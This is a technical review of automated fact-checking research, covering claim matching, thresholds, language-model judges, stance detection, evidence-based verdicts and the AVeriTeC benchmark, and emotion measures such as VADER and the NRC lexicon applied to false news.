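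Even when a match exists, most of the ten candidates are irrelevant. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025), six people judged 16,000 pairs, each consisting of a MultiClaim post and a fact-check that an embedding model had retrieved for it. Only 16% were relevant. For searches within one language, about two of the ten nearest fact-checks were relevant on average, and about four in English.

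Success@10 can also understate a system's performance. Fact-checkers link only a few of the posts that make a claim, so a system may find a suitable fact-check and get no credit because the link is missing. The organisers inferred 3,351 additional links, for instance when two posts shared one fact-check and only one of them was linked to a second, but many links are still missing.

About 15% of the links in MultiClaim depend on an image or video, and Peng and colleagues consider those posts impossible to match from text alone. If the test posts were similar, a text-based system should not have scored much above 0.85, yet the winner reached 0.96 when the post and fact-check were in the same language. The newer posts may have depended less on images, or systems may have placed the right fact-check among the first ten because it was on the same topic, even though the claim appeared only in the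 image.

### Choosing a threshold

A system needs a threshold score below which it rejects every candidate, so that it can report when no earlier fact-check matches. A high threshold misses true matches. In the data of Shaar and colleagues, only 201 of the 768 true pairs had a TF-IDF cosine above 0.25, 128 were above 0.50, and 55 were above 0.75. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches, which make up a larger share of all matches when more of the posts are new. In an invented example, a system correctly matches 90% of repeated claims and wrongly matches 5% of new ones. If 100 of 1,000 posts repeat a checked claim, it produces 90 correct matches and 45 false ones. If only 20 do, it produces 18 correct matches and 49 false ones.

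Developers sometimes choose thresholds rather casually. In *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching*, Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025) set the threshold for a small embedding model at a cosine similarity of 0.64 because that was the median for true matches in a separate set of pairs. A threshold set at the median rejects about half of the true matches. It reached an F1 of 77%, but a lower threshold would probably have done better, because the false pairs in their test were mostly about unrelated subjects. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool for journalists that shows earlier fact-checks with a match score above 40. To avoid distant matches, one of its two searches uses only the first 100 characters of a text, so it can miss a claim further down a long post.

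Language models can also score relevance by the probability they give to the answer "Yes" when asked whether a fact-check is relevant. This number is hard to interpret. Vykopal and colleagues found that, with the same short prompt, the threshold that best separated relevant from irrelevant pairs was 0.99 for Mistral Large and 0.05 for Qwen2.5 7B. Asking a model to state its confidence may not help either. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model looked for passages that contradict each other. On two datasets, its stated confidence was between 0.85 and 0.99 for every contradiction it reported, so the planned threshold of 0.40 never changed a verdict.

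### Language models as judges

Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga tested language models on 1,000 pairs of a tweet and a claim checked by Snopes, a site that investigates rumours. The best, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached an F1 of 97.2%. The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Three of the four models did better when asked whether two claims referred to the same event than when asked whether one matched the other. Prompts containing "true or false" led some models to check the facts instead of comparing the claims. In a follow-up, *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs* (Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga, 2025), one model wrote the prompt for another, which raised the best F1 of the small model Mistral 7B from 95.0% to 96.9%.

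These scores are high partly because the test was easy. The researchers made the 500 false pairs by giving each tweet a checked claim that belonged to a different tweet, so most false pairs had nothing in common. In practice, a judge receives only candidates that a search has already found to be similar. Vykopal and colleagues tested seven models on such candidates. Mistral 7B reached a macro-F1 of at most 71%, even with English translations, and the best model, Mistral Large, reached 82%.

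Their error rates show what a fact-checker would see. The table applies them to 1,000 retrieved pairs, of which 160 are relevant.

| Model and prompt | Relevant pairs accepted | Relevant pairs missed | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no examples | 154 | 6 | 227 | 40% |
| Mistral Large, task description and ten examples | 130 | 30 | 76 | 63% |
| Command R+, no examples | 78 | 82 | 25 | 76% |

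A fact-checker who reads every suggestion might prefer the first row, since it misses almost nothing and still removes 73% of the irrelevant pairs. A platform that attaches warnings automatically could not accept any of the three. All the models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. Part of the remaining error comes from disagreement about what counts as relevant. When several human judges rated the same pairs, their agreement was only about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

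Most of the models' mistakes resembled those of an embedding search. Vykopal and colleagues read 420 wrong answers and attributed about 65% to the post and the fact-check sharing a topic. In one case, a post said that 75 residents of a retirement home in Graz had been vaccinated and only 9 were still alive. The candidate fact-check covered a claim that 70% of people in hospital with Covid-19 were vaccinated. Llama 3.1 70B's output distinguished deaths in a single home from hospital patients, but still accepted the match because both texts cast doubt on the vaccine. Rastogi (2025), in *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, reports the same fault in an embedding system, which ranked wrong fact-checks highly because they named the same people or places as the post.

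Newer judges can be precise and still miss many contradictions. The contradiction detector in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* had 95% precision and 79% recall on pairs that had passed a similarity filter. On a harder set of contradictions between independently written passages, the filter let through 84% of the pairs and the judge recognised 67%. The filter and judge together would have caught about 60%. Another version of the judge had to choose one pair of claims to compare, and its recall fell from 86% to 52% as the number of claims in a passage rose from one to six. Finding contradictions is a different task from claim matching, but long social media posts present the same difficulty.

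Language models have brought only small gains as rerankers in a related task, finding the scientific paper behind a post. In *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), having a language model verify the candidate papers raised the system's average ranking score from 0.742 to 0.757.

### When an old verdict applies to a new claim

A match alone does not justify copying the earlier verdict, because matching claims can contradict each other. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga define two claims as matching if the same evidence can settle both, so "the sky is blue" matches "the sky is red". In a real pair from their data, one text says that the series *Friends* would stay on Netflix in 2019, and the other says that Netflix had announced its removal after the end of 2018. A single fact-check can answer both, with opposite verdicts. Two models rejected the pair because the texts contradict each other. This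 is an error under the dataset's labels, but it would be the right decision for a system that copies verdicts.

Reversing the verdict only sometimes works. If a fact-check finds a claim false, the claim's plain denial is true. But if the fact-check found too little evidence for the claim, there may also be too little for its denial, and a verdict of "half true" has no useful opposite.

An old verdict carries over when the reasons for it also apply to the new claim, so whether a changed detail matters depends on those reasons. One tweet in the Snopes data said that cameras on two British motorways would fine anyone driving above 70 miles per hour, while the checked claim gave the limit as 72. Models rejected the match because the numbers differed. If the fact-checkers had found that nobody had switched on any such cameras, both versions would be false regardless of the number. If they had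 found that the cameras were real but the limit was wrong, the verdict would apply only to the claim of 72.

Matching claims that differ only in a name requires the same care. Magomere and colleagues treat "According to a Harvard study" and "According to an Oxford study" as versions of one claim, since people often adapt a rumour to a new audience. A fact-check that disproves the supposed finding applies to both versions, but one that only establishes that Harvard published no such study doesn't show whether Oxford did.

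Dates are harder because posts often leave them out. Shaar and colleagues pair an October 2018 tweet saying that Kim Kardashian and Kanye West "are splitting up" with a fact-check of the claim that they announced a divorce that month. Kardashian filed for divorce in February 2021. A post from that week with the same words would match the 2018 fact-check almost perfectly, but the old verdict would be wrong. To catch this error, a system must compare the dates of the post and the fact-check as well as their texts.

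Other pairs in the same data match only in part. In one debate, a speaker said an opponent had supported the intervention in Libya and done business with Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. PolitiFact had checked each half separately, so neither verdict covers the whole remark. In another pair, Senator Elizabeth Warren tweeted that everyone should have access to affordable "gender-affirming health care". The linked fact-check is about whether she had argued that taxpayers must fund sex reassignment surgery. Its verdict applies to other people's description of her position, so a system that copied the verdict would attach it to a tweet that doesn't contain the claim.

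## Deciding whether evidence supports or refutes a claim

When no earlier fact-check settles a claim, a system has to judge it from other texts. The texts most similar to the claim may confirm it, deny it or only mention it. The Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition with 50 teams, tested whether programs could tell these cases apart.

### The Fake News Challenge

Each program received a headline and the body of a news article and had to identify the article's stance, meaning its position on the headline. An article could agree, disagree, discuss the headline without taking a side, or be unrelated to it. In *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018) give the example of a headline that blames Israel for floods in Gaza, saying it opened dams. One article disagrees, because it quotes an Israeli statement that southern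 Israel has no dams. It also reports that at least 80 families left their homes as the water rose, and a program that considered only that sentence would wrongly classify the article as agreeing.

*A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge* (Riedel, Augenstein and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that came third in the challenge. The system counted how often each of 5,000 common words occurred in the headline and in the article, and calculated the TF-IDF cosine similarity between the two texts. A neural network with a single hidden layer turned these 10,001 numbers into a label. The system scored 81.72%, 0.3 points below the winner. The table shows how it labelled the test pairs.

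| True stance | Pairs | Labelled agree | Labelled disagree | Labelled discuss | Labelled unrelated | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 1,903 | 838 | 12 | 939 | 114 | 44.0% |
| Disagree | 697 | 179 | 46 | 356 | 116 | 6.6% |
| Discuss | 4,464 | 523 | 46 | 3,633 | 262 | 81.4% |
| Unrelated | 18,349 | 53 | 3 | 330 | 17,963 | 97.9% |

The system was good at recognising unrelated articles, which was easy because the organisers had made those pairs by joining headlines to articles on other topics. It recognised only 46 of the 697 articles that disagreed with their headlines, and labelled almost four times as many of them "agree".

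The overall score was high because of the scoring rule. A program earned a quarter of a point for correctly judging whether a pair was related, and another three quarters for the right stance on a related pair. The whole test was worth 11,651 points. A program that separated the pairs perfectly and then answered "discuss" for every related article would have earned

0.25 × 18,349 + 0.25 × 7,064 + 0.75 × 4,464 = 9,701 points

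This is 83.3% of the total, more than the winning team's score. Hanselowski and colleagues, who pointed out the problem, rescored the top three systems by macro-F1. All three reached about 0.6, compared with 0.44 for the program that always answers "discuss". The new measure moved the Darmstadt team from second place to first. Four of the researchers had been on that team, but their objection to the original rule still holds.

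On "disagree" alone, the winner had an F1 score of 0.04, Riedel and colleagues' system had 0.11 and the Darmstadt system had 0.15. Five people labelled 200 pairs, and their combined answers scored 0.67. They found the task hard too, and their agreement with each other on related pairs was only 0.22, where 0 is chance.

The programs failed to recognise disagreement partly because they relied on single words. Words such as "reports" and "allegedly" made them answer "discuss", and they had few signs of disagreement besides words such as "false" and "hoax". Lists of sentiment and emotion words did not help. The evidence on lists of refuting words is mixed. *Combining Similarity Features and Deep Representation Learning for Stance Detection* (2018) summarises another team's ablation, in which such a list was among the most helpful features, along with word overlap and TF-IDF cosine. Hanselowski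 and colleagues found that a similar list on its own did no better than always giving the most common label, so it may be useful only when combined with other features.

A shortage of examples also contributed, since only 2% of the pairs in the competition were disagreements. Hanselowski and colleagues trained and tested the same three systems on reader comments from New York Times debates, where disagreements made up 10% of the pairs. F1 on "disagree" rose to between 0.48 and 0.60. "Discuss" was the rarest label in the comments, and F1 on it fell below 0.2.

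### Scoring each passage against the claim

Later systems replaced word counts with neural networks trained to recognise entailment and contradiction. Such a system works in four steps:

1. A retriever finds the passages closest to the claim, often only a handful of sentences.
2. The system joins each passage to the claim, which gives one input per passage.
3. A neural network processes each input and scores how likely the passage is to support the claim, to refute it or to do neither.
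4. A rule or a second model combines the scores into a verdict.

The network in the third step is built like the cross-encoders that rerank search results, but its training is different. It learned from pairs of texts that people had labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither, so it can give a high score for contradiction to a passage that shares nearly all its words with the claim. It converts its raw scores z into probabilities by the formula

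p(label) = exp(z(label)) / Σ exp(z)

where the sum runs over the three labels. The table gives invented probabilities for three passages about the claim "The vaccine causes infertility".

| Passage | Supports | Refutes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A trial with 40,000 people found no effect on fertility" | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| "Many women ask whether the vaccine causes infertility" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
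| "A nurse insists that the vaccine causes infertility" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Averaging the probabilities would give "not enough information" by a narrow margin, while using the strongest single score would give "refuted". Averaging allows weak passages to outweigh a decisive one, but the strongest score may come from a single misreading. Neither rule accounts for a large trial being better evidence than a nurse's opinion.

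Scoring each passage separately doesn't work when the evidence is spread over several passages. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, illustrate this with the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. One passage names Mira as Acme's founder, another gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third describes Alder as a French city. None of the three supports the claim alone, so an accurate entailment model would answer "neither" each time. No rule for combining those answers could produce the right verdict, so the system has to process the passages together.

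In *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) tried to detect contradictions by combining text similarity with sentiment. Their program extracts events from the claim and the evidence and labels the relation between them as causing, preventing, enabling or intending. It treats two texts as opposites if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.54 and a sentiment classifier labels one positive and the other negative.

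To decide which texts to compare, the researchers tested three options on five pairs of claims and evidence that they had chosen as contradictory. Whole claims and whole evidence had an average similarity of 0.76, but the sentiment classifier gave the correct polarities in only 20% of cases. For short triples of subject, relation and object, the similarity was 0.61 and the polarities were correct in 80% of cases. For the event phrases alone, the figures were 0.50 and 50%. It is unclear what the percentages are based on, because 50% is impossible if each of the five pairs counts once. The five selected pairs illustrate the problem but are not evidence of how common it is.

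Opposite sentiment is also a poor sign of contradiction. Rebboud and colleagues discuss the claim that employee morale declines in companies with strict dress codes. The evidence is a survey that found higher job satisfaction in companies with relaxed dress codes. The claim is negative and the evidence is positive, but the survey supports the claim if anything. On 86 pairs selected because the program's rules should apply to them, the program reached an F1 of 0.50, compared with 0.67 for the language model GPT-4o mini.

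### Right verdicts without the evidence

A classifier can sometimes predict the right label from the claim alone, without using the evidence. In FEVER, annotators tended to word true and false claims differently. For example, claims containing "did not" were more likely to be false. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed that claim-only classifiers were competitive with the best models that also used the evidence. A high score on FEVER is therefore weak evidence that a model compares the claim with the evidence.

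Schuster and colleagues built a test set, FEVER-Symmetric, in which the wording of a claim cannot reveal its label. Suppose the original claim is "The bridge opened in 1932" and the evidence confirms that date. The researchers would add a second claim, "The bridge opened in 1945", and a second piece of evidence that gives 1945. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence yields four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once. A classifier that is given only the claim must produce the same answer both times, so it is right exactly half the time.

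Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, used this set to check a new method of classifying sentences by their embeddings. Given only the claims, the method ranked a claim with one label above a claim with the other 50.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. It beat a standard method on three other datasets, so its failure here probably reflects the design of the test set. But the set has only 316 claims, and random labels gave results between 42% and 58%, so an experiment of this size could miss a weak cue.

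Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) ran the reverse test in *Automatic Fake News Detection* by removing the claim. They used claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, with web search results as evidence. The models usually did best with the evidence alone, and adding the claim made little difference or lowered the score. A model that judged whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim would need both texts. One explanation is that some search results already reveal the verdict, for instance by reporting that a rumour is a hoax. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a later analysis that found such results for most of the false claims in one dataset of web evidence.

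*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers prepared 1,000 new claims from 2024 for a competition and guarded against leaks and missing evidence. The evidence had to date from before the claim. One annotator wrote questions and answers about the claim and chose a verdict. A second annotator, who saw only the claim and those questions and answers, chose a verdict independently. If the two disagreed, another pair of annotators repeated the process. If that pair also disagreed, the organisers discarded the claim.

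Even with these precautions, a system could get about 72% of the test claims right by guessing "refuted" every time. The competition therefore also scored the evidence.

### What the AVeriTeC score counts

A system gets credit for a claim only if its verdict is right and its evidence covers enough of the annotators' evidence. To measure coverage, a language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks which of them the system's evidence supports:

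evidence recall = (annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports) / (all of the annotators' facts)

AVeriTeC score = (claims with the right verdict and evidence recall above 0.5) / (all claims)

One claim in the dataset is that the United States has succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. The annotators found that emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007 but rose in 2018, and they chose the verdict for conflicting or selective evidence. Suppose the language model splits this evidence into three facts, one for each year. A system that found only the 2007 and 2017 figures would have a recall of 0.67, which is enough, but it would probably answer "supported" and get no credit. A system that found only the rise in 2018 would get no credit even if it gave the right verdict, because its recall would be only 0.33.

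The winner of the 2025 competition scored 33.17%, the runner-up 27.07% and the organisers' baseline 20.23%. The winner was right on 49% of claims about quotations but only 17% of claims about numbers. No system scored above 10% on claims labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", and some systems never gave those verdicts. This has little effect on competition scores, because the two labels cover only 6% of the claims, but in a newsroom the software would give a definite answer when the evidence is insufficient or conflicting.

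A score of 33% may understate how many verdicts were correct, because some systems found good evidence that differed from the annotators'. For a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, for example, both the country's rank in Africa and the average consumption per person could be valid evidence. People who rated 198 samples of the systems' evidence judged 79% to be mostly or very relevant to the claim, but found that 41% covered little or none of the annotators' evidence. The automatic recall measure correlated with their ratings of coverage at only about 0.4.

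This was still better than in the first competition in 2024, when the organisers compared evidence by matching words and the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking. By the old measure, the 2025 baseline scored higher than the winner (0.50 against 0.41).

### Language models that search and read

*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the winning system, one of the simplest. The organisers supplied about 600 readable web documents for each claim. The system divided them into chunks of up to 2,048 characters and used embeddings to find the 40 chunks closest to the claim. From these it picked ten that were close to the claim but different from each other, so that the language model would not receive the same news story repeatedly. It then added the text before and after each chunk, which brought the total to about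 33 pages.

In a single run, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, wrote up to ten questions about the claim, answered them with references to the sources, and rated each of the four possible verdicts from 1 to 5. The system chose the verdict with the highest rating. Ullrich and Drchal attribute the win mainly to the amount of text they gave the model, since the baseline selected single sentences. They also note that the training data of a recent model such as Qwen3 may have included some of the claims.

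This procedure can solve the Acme example because the model processes all the passages together. It also avoids a fixed rule for combining scores. However, nobody can see how much each passage influenced the verdict, and the questions and answers may not reflect that influence.

Other teams had a language model plan the search. The runner-up's model wrote an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim, and the system then searched for documents that resembled the article. In another system, a model wrote several questions, searched for the answers and tried to reach a verdict. If the evidence was insufficient, it wrote more questions and searched again.

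A small test by Akhtar and colleagues suggests that such planning matters on the open web. For each of 20 claims, they checked whether a web search found all the necessary evidence. Searching for the claim itself succeeded for 6 claims, searching for questions written by a language model for 9, and searching for questions written by annotators for 16. The organisers' full set of queries, which also used the annotators' answers, succeeded for 19. Unlike a newsroom checking a new claim, the winning system had a collection of documents that the organisers had already gathered with those queries, along with the annotators' sources, so it could search with the claim alone.

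In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write questions, search for answers and give a verdict. They rewarded it for the right verdict and for questions and answers that matched the annotators' wording. Removing the rewards for questions and answers lowered the best version's AVeriTeC score from 48.0% to 31.0%, but lowered its verdict accuracy only from 70.2% to 62.8%. Since the researchers used the old word-matching measure both to reward the model and to score it, part of the gain probably comes from imitating the annotators' phrasing.

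Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, left the model unchanged and gave it instructions based on the guidelines of the news agency AFP. The instructions cover tasks such as judging a source's credibility and checking whether two sources are independent. The model selects the relevant instructions at each step. Using the instructions raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and most of the gain came from better searches. The small model GPT-4o mini reached 74.2% with the instructions, compared with 70.8% for the larger GPT-4o without them.

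The table compares the best results. They are based on different claims and measures, so the higher numbers do not show that fact-checking software more than doubled its accuracy in a year.

| System | Claims | What had to be right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullrich and Drchal, 2025 | 1,000 from 2024 | Verdict and evidence, compared by facts | 33.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 500 from 2020 or earlier | Verdict and evidence, compared by words | 48.0% |
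| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 491 from 2020 or earlier | Verdict only | 76.9% |

About 61% of those claims were labelled "refuted", so a system that always gave that verdict would score only 16 points below the 76.9%. The macro-F1 was 47.7%, which suggests that the system did badly on the rare verdicts. The claims were also several years old, so the fact-checks may have been in the models' training data.

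A successor competition in 2026 used claims that combine text with images. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* reports the results.

 This 2026 paper lists a best verdict score of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for the baseline.

### Errors with the evidence in hand

Chen and colleagues regard the search for evidence as a major bottleneck. They note that earlier systems reached 54% to 73% accuracy when they found their own evidence, and more than 81% when given gold evidence. Nearly a fifth of the verdicts could therefore be wrong even with gold evidence.

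In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by checking 293 claims twice with the same small language model, a version of Qwen 3.5. The claims came from AVeriTeC, FEVER and FEVER 2.0, a later set that people wrote to mislead fact-checking systems. In the first run, the system searched small collections containing only the annotators' evidence. In the second, it searched all of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, large collections of archived web pages. The table shows the accuracy of a single search that combined BM25 with embeddings.

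| Claims | Annotators' evidence only | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% |

The AVeriTeC result in the full collections is low partly because sources were missing. For 60 of the 99 claims, the collections lacked at least one page the annotators had cited.

In the small collections, the search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but the system still gave a wrong verdict on 56 of those 226. In 33 of these cases, it answered "not enough information" although the evidence settled the claim. The language model gave that answer in 15 cases. In the other 18, the model gave a different answer, which an automatic check changed to "not enough information".

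The researchers added checks to stop the system from giving verdicts it could not justify. One check looked for reporting words such as "said" or "declared" and tested whether the evidence identified the speaker. It rejected a verdict on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook the noun "states" for a reporting verb. In another case, the model's written reasoning correctly refuted a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers, but the model then gave the verdict "supported". A check detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. On AVeriTeC, the checks reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

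When the model itself gave no verdict, it often applied a stricter standard than the annotators. It did not treat a description of a film as science fiction as refuting the claim that it is a horror film, which is defensible. In four cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, but the model did not treat this as proving anything about the event itself. The food stamp claim also began as satire, so the model could fail on it in the same way even if a search found the publisher's description of itself.

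Larger models did not remove the problem. The researchers gave ten language models identical evidence, and each answered "not enough information" for some claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, ranging from 17 to 82 out of 215. A Qwen model with 122 billion parameters was right on 66% of the AVeriTeC claims, while one with 9 billion was right on 72%. All ten were open models, so the result may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

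Systems that planned further queries were not detectably more accurate either, though they used about two to ten times as many model calls as a single search. With about 100 claims in each dataset, the experiment could detect only net differences of at least roughly 8 to 12 claims. Even with identical inputs, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated one run.

The results on claims labelled "not enough information" show most directly how related text can be mistaken for evidence. The two FEVER datasets supplied 65 such claims. For 39 of them, the small collections contained nothing on the subject, and the system answered 38 correctly, so it was not guessing from the wording of the claim. When the system searched all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the subject of these claims, and its correct answers for all 65 fell from 49 to 14. In 48 of the 51 cases marked wrong, it declared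 the claim supported or refuted. Some of those verdicts may be right, since the annotators could not have read all 5.4 million pages.

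## How emotional wording is measured and whether false claims contain more of it

A claim's wording is available as soon as someone posts it, but the evidence may take days to appear. Many developers therefore give their classifiers emotion features, because they assume that false claims use more emotional language than true ones. Testing that assumption requires measuring emotion numerically, and the common methods also measure several things besides emotion.

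### Word lists

The simplest method uses a list of words that people have linked to emotions. Two of the best known are LIWC, short for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, and the NRC lexicon, also known as EmoLex. Ghanem, Rosso and Rangel (2018), in *An Emotional Analysis of False Information in Social Media and News Articles*, used a version of LIWC with 4,500 words and four emotional categories: sadness, anger, positive emotion and negative emotion. The NRC lexicon has 14,181 words and eight emotions: anger, fear, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust. A program usually counts the listed words and divides by the length of the text:

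anger score = (words listed under anger) / (all words in the text)

A 20-word post with two such words scores 0.10.

Emotion word lists ignore how a writer uses a word. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel, 2021) shows examples of Twitter rumours with the words that the NRC lexicon picks out. "Police" and "law" count as trust, "food" counts as joy even in the name of a television channel, and "strike" counts as anger in a report of an air strike. A claim about the police therefore scores for trust even if it accuses them of a crime, so the score partly reflects the subject of the text.

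Pröllochs and colleagues asked people to rate the sentiment and emotions of rumours and compared the ratings with the lexicon's scores. The correlations were 0.11 for sentiment and 0.13 for emotions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Correlations this low mean that the scores are a very weak guide to how any single rumour reads to people. The researchers still take the results as support for the method because both correlations are positive and statistically significant.

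### A worked example with VADER

VADER, which C. J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert released in 2014, is a word list with rules for combining the words. It was designed for social media. Ten people rated each entry from −4 to 4, and the average became its value. "Great" has a value of 3.1, "good" 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5. The program then adjusts these values:

- An intensifier such as "very" directly before the word moves its value 0.293 further from zero.
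- A negation such as "not" among the three preceding words multiplies the value by −0.74.
- Capitals in an otherwise normal sentence move the value 0.733 further from zero, and each exclamation mark, up to four, moves the total by 0.292.
- The word "but" halves the values before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.

Finally, the program adds up the adjusted values and converts the total x to a score between −1 and 1:

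score = x / √(x² + 15)

| Sentence | Total x | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The new bridge is horrible | −2.50 | −0.54 |
| The new bridge is very horrible | −2.79 | −0.58 |
| The new bridge is not horrible | 1.85 | 0.43 |
| The new bridge is not very horrible | 2.07 | 0.47 |
| The new bridge is HORRIBLE!!! | −4.11 | −0.73 |
| The old bridge was great but the new one is horrible | −2.20 | −0.49 |

Multiplying by −0.74 instead of −1 makes "not horrible" weaker as praise than "horrible" is as criticism, which seems right. The rules work less well together. "Not very horrible" gets a higher score than "not horrible", because the program first strengthens "horrible" and then reverses it, though most readers would take it as fainter praise. Capitals and exclamation marks change the score a good deal but not what the sentence asserts. They are common in posts and rare in newspapers, so comparing scores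 between the two would partly measure capitals and punctuation.

The conversion also makes long texts hard to tell apart. An article with a total of −25 scores −0.99, and one with a total of −50 scores −1.00 after rounding. VADER therefore suits a single claim better than a whole article. Dividing by length, as with the other lists, gives headlines more extreme scores, because one listed word makes up 10% of a ten-word headline but only 0.3% of a 300-word passage.

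### Trained classifiers and language models

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled with emotions. Like an entailment model, it gives each label a probability. Because it processes whole sentences, it can learn that "air strike" in a news report does not express anger. But it can assign only the labels in its training data, and one trained on tweets may mislabel the formal language of a news agency.

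A language model can rate emotions without labelled examples. The user describes the emotions in a prompt and requests a rating for each, such as fear from 0 to 10. The model can take context into account, including irony that reverses the tone, and the prompt can specify whose emotion to rate. But another prompt or model may give the same text a different rating, as with relevance scores in claim matching.

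### Expressed and aroused emotion

The emotion a text expresses can differ from the emotion it arouses in readers. "The reservoir above the town will overflow by midnight" has hardly any emotional words, but it could terrify the people who live there. Word lists measure only the emotion a claim expresses. Researchers have to question readers or examine their replies to study the emotion it arouses.

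Studies sometimes blur this distinction. Pröllochs and colleagues write about the language of rumours, but they counted the emotional words in the replies. They found that replies to false rumours had higher shares of disgust, fear and surprise, while replies to true rumours had higher shares of anger, anticipation, joy, sadness and trust.

The scoring also limits the result, because the shares of the eight emotions always add up to 100%. If the only emotional word in a long reply is fearful, the reply counts as 100% fear. The scores can show that replies to false rumours contained a different mix of emotions, but not that they contained more emotion overall.

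### Comparing true and false texts

Reali (2025), in *Fake News are Easier, More Emotional and Less Complex*, compared 6,381 sentences from fake news with 9,229 from real news, drawn from 1,543 Spanish-language articles from several countries. Reali used a list of about 14,000 Spanish words that people had rated for valence (how happy or sad a word made them feel) and arousal (how active or quiet). To capture both happy and sad extremes, Reali measured how far each word's valence was from the average, then took the mean of these distances for each sentence.

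Valence was more extreme in the fake news, with a t-value of 2.21, which is statistically significant. The size of the difference follows from that value and the numbers of sentences. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, is

d = 2.21 × √(1/6,381 + 1/9,229) = 0.04

By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. If valence scores follow a roughly normal distribution, a random sentence from the fake news would be more extreme than a random one from the real news about 51% of the time. Even the statistical significance is doubtful, because the test treated sentences from the same article as independent. Arousal did not differ significantly. Of the claims in the paper's title, "more emotional" therefore has the weakest evidence. The difference in preposition use, which Reali takes as a sign of complexity, was about five times as large.

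Veridica, a Romanian fact-checking site, reports a stronger pattern in *știrile false pun accentul pe emoții negative și au o gramatică specifică* (2026), whose title means that false news stresses negative emotions and has a specific grammar. The analysis covers about 3,000 articles in four categories: real news, fake news, disinformation and war propaganda. A trained classifier found surprise to be the main emotion in all four, but Veridica describes anger and fear as much more common in fake news than in real news.

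That description does not include an effect size. The classifier that Veridica names, twitter-xlm-roberta-base-sentiment, in its standard form labels texts only as positive, neutral or negative, so the figures for anger and fear must have come from a further step or a modified version. Without knowing how that worked, it is hard to judge how much weight the finding deserves.

Different kinds of false text also differ in their emotional wording. Ghanem and colleagues combined five word lists covering 17 emotions and applied them to 31,550 news texts and 152,026 tweets. The table lists the three emotions that most helped a classifier identify each kind of false information.

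| Kind | News texts | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | surprise, negative emotion, liking | surprise, negative emotion, fear |
| Hoaxes | hope, anger, liking | liking, disgust, anticipation |
| Propaganda | joy, fear, calmness | fear, hope, calmness |
| Satire | disgust, negative emotion, positive emotion | positive emotion, disgust, sadness |

Clickbait has the clearest pattern, which fits its purpose of making people click. For hoaxes, the two collections share only one emotion, "liking". On the news texts, a classifier that used only emotion recognised hoaxes just 4% more often than random guessing did. Ghanem and colleagues attribute this to hoax writers avoiding a suspicious tone, because a hoax has to pass for ordinary news. If they are right, emotional wording is least useful for detecting false stories that are meant to be believed.

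Their explanation of propaganda is less convincing. They interpret the mix of joy, fear and calmness as a deliberate shift between extremes to manipulate opinion. But joy is missing from the list for tweets, and one could invent a similar explanation for almost any three emotions. The "disgust" in satire may partly come from the word lists, since the examples include jokes about a trash bin and missing toilet paper.

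The emotions that differed most clearly between real and false information included joy, disgust, surprise and trust. Anger, which people often associate with false news, was not among those that differed significantly in both collections.

### Outlet, topic and genre

The labels in these collections often depend on the publisher. Ghanem and colleagues took their real news from an archive of news agency and newspaper text, and their satire, hoaxes and propaganda from seven unreliable sites. The clickbait came from a separate collection of headlines, while the other texts were article openings of up to 300 words. A single emotional word therefore counted for far more in the clickbait. Each tweet received the label of its account, so an accurate tweet from a propaganda account counted as propaganda.

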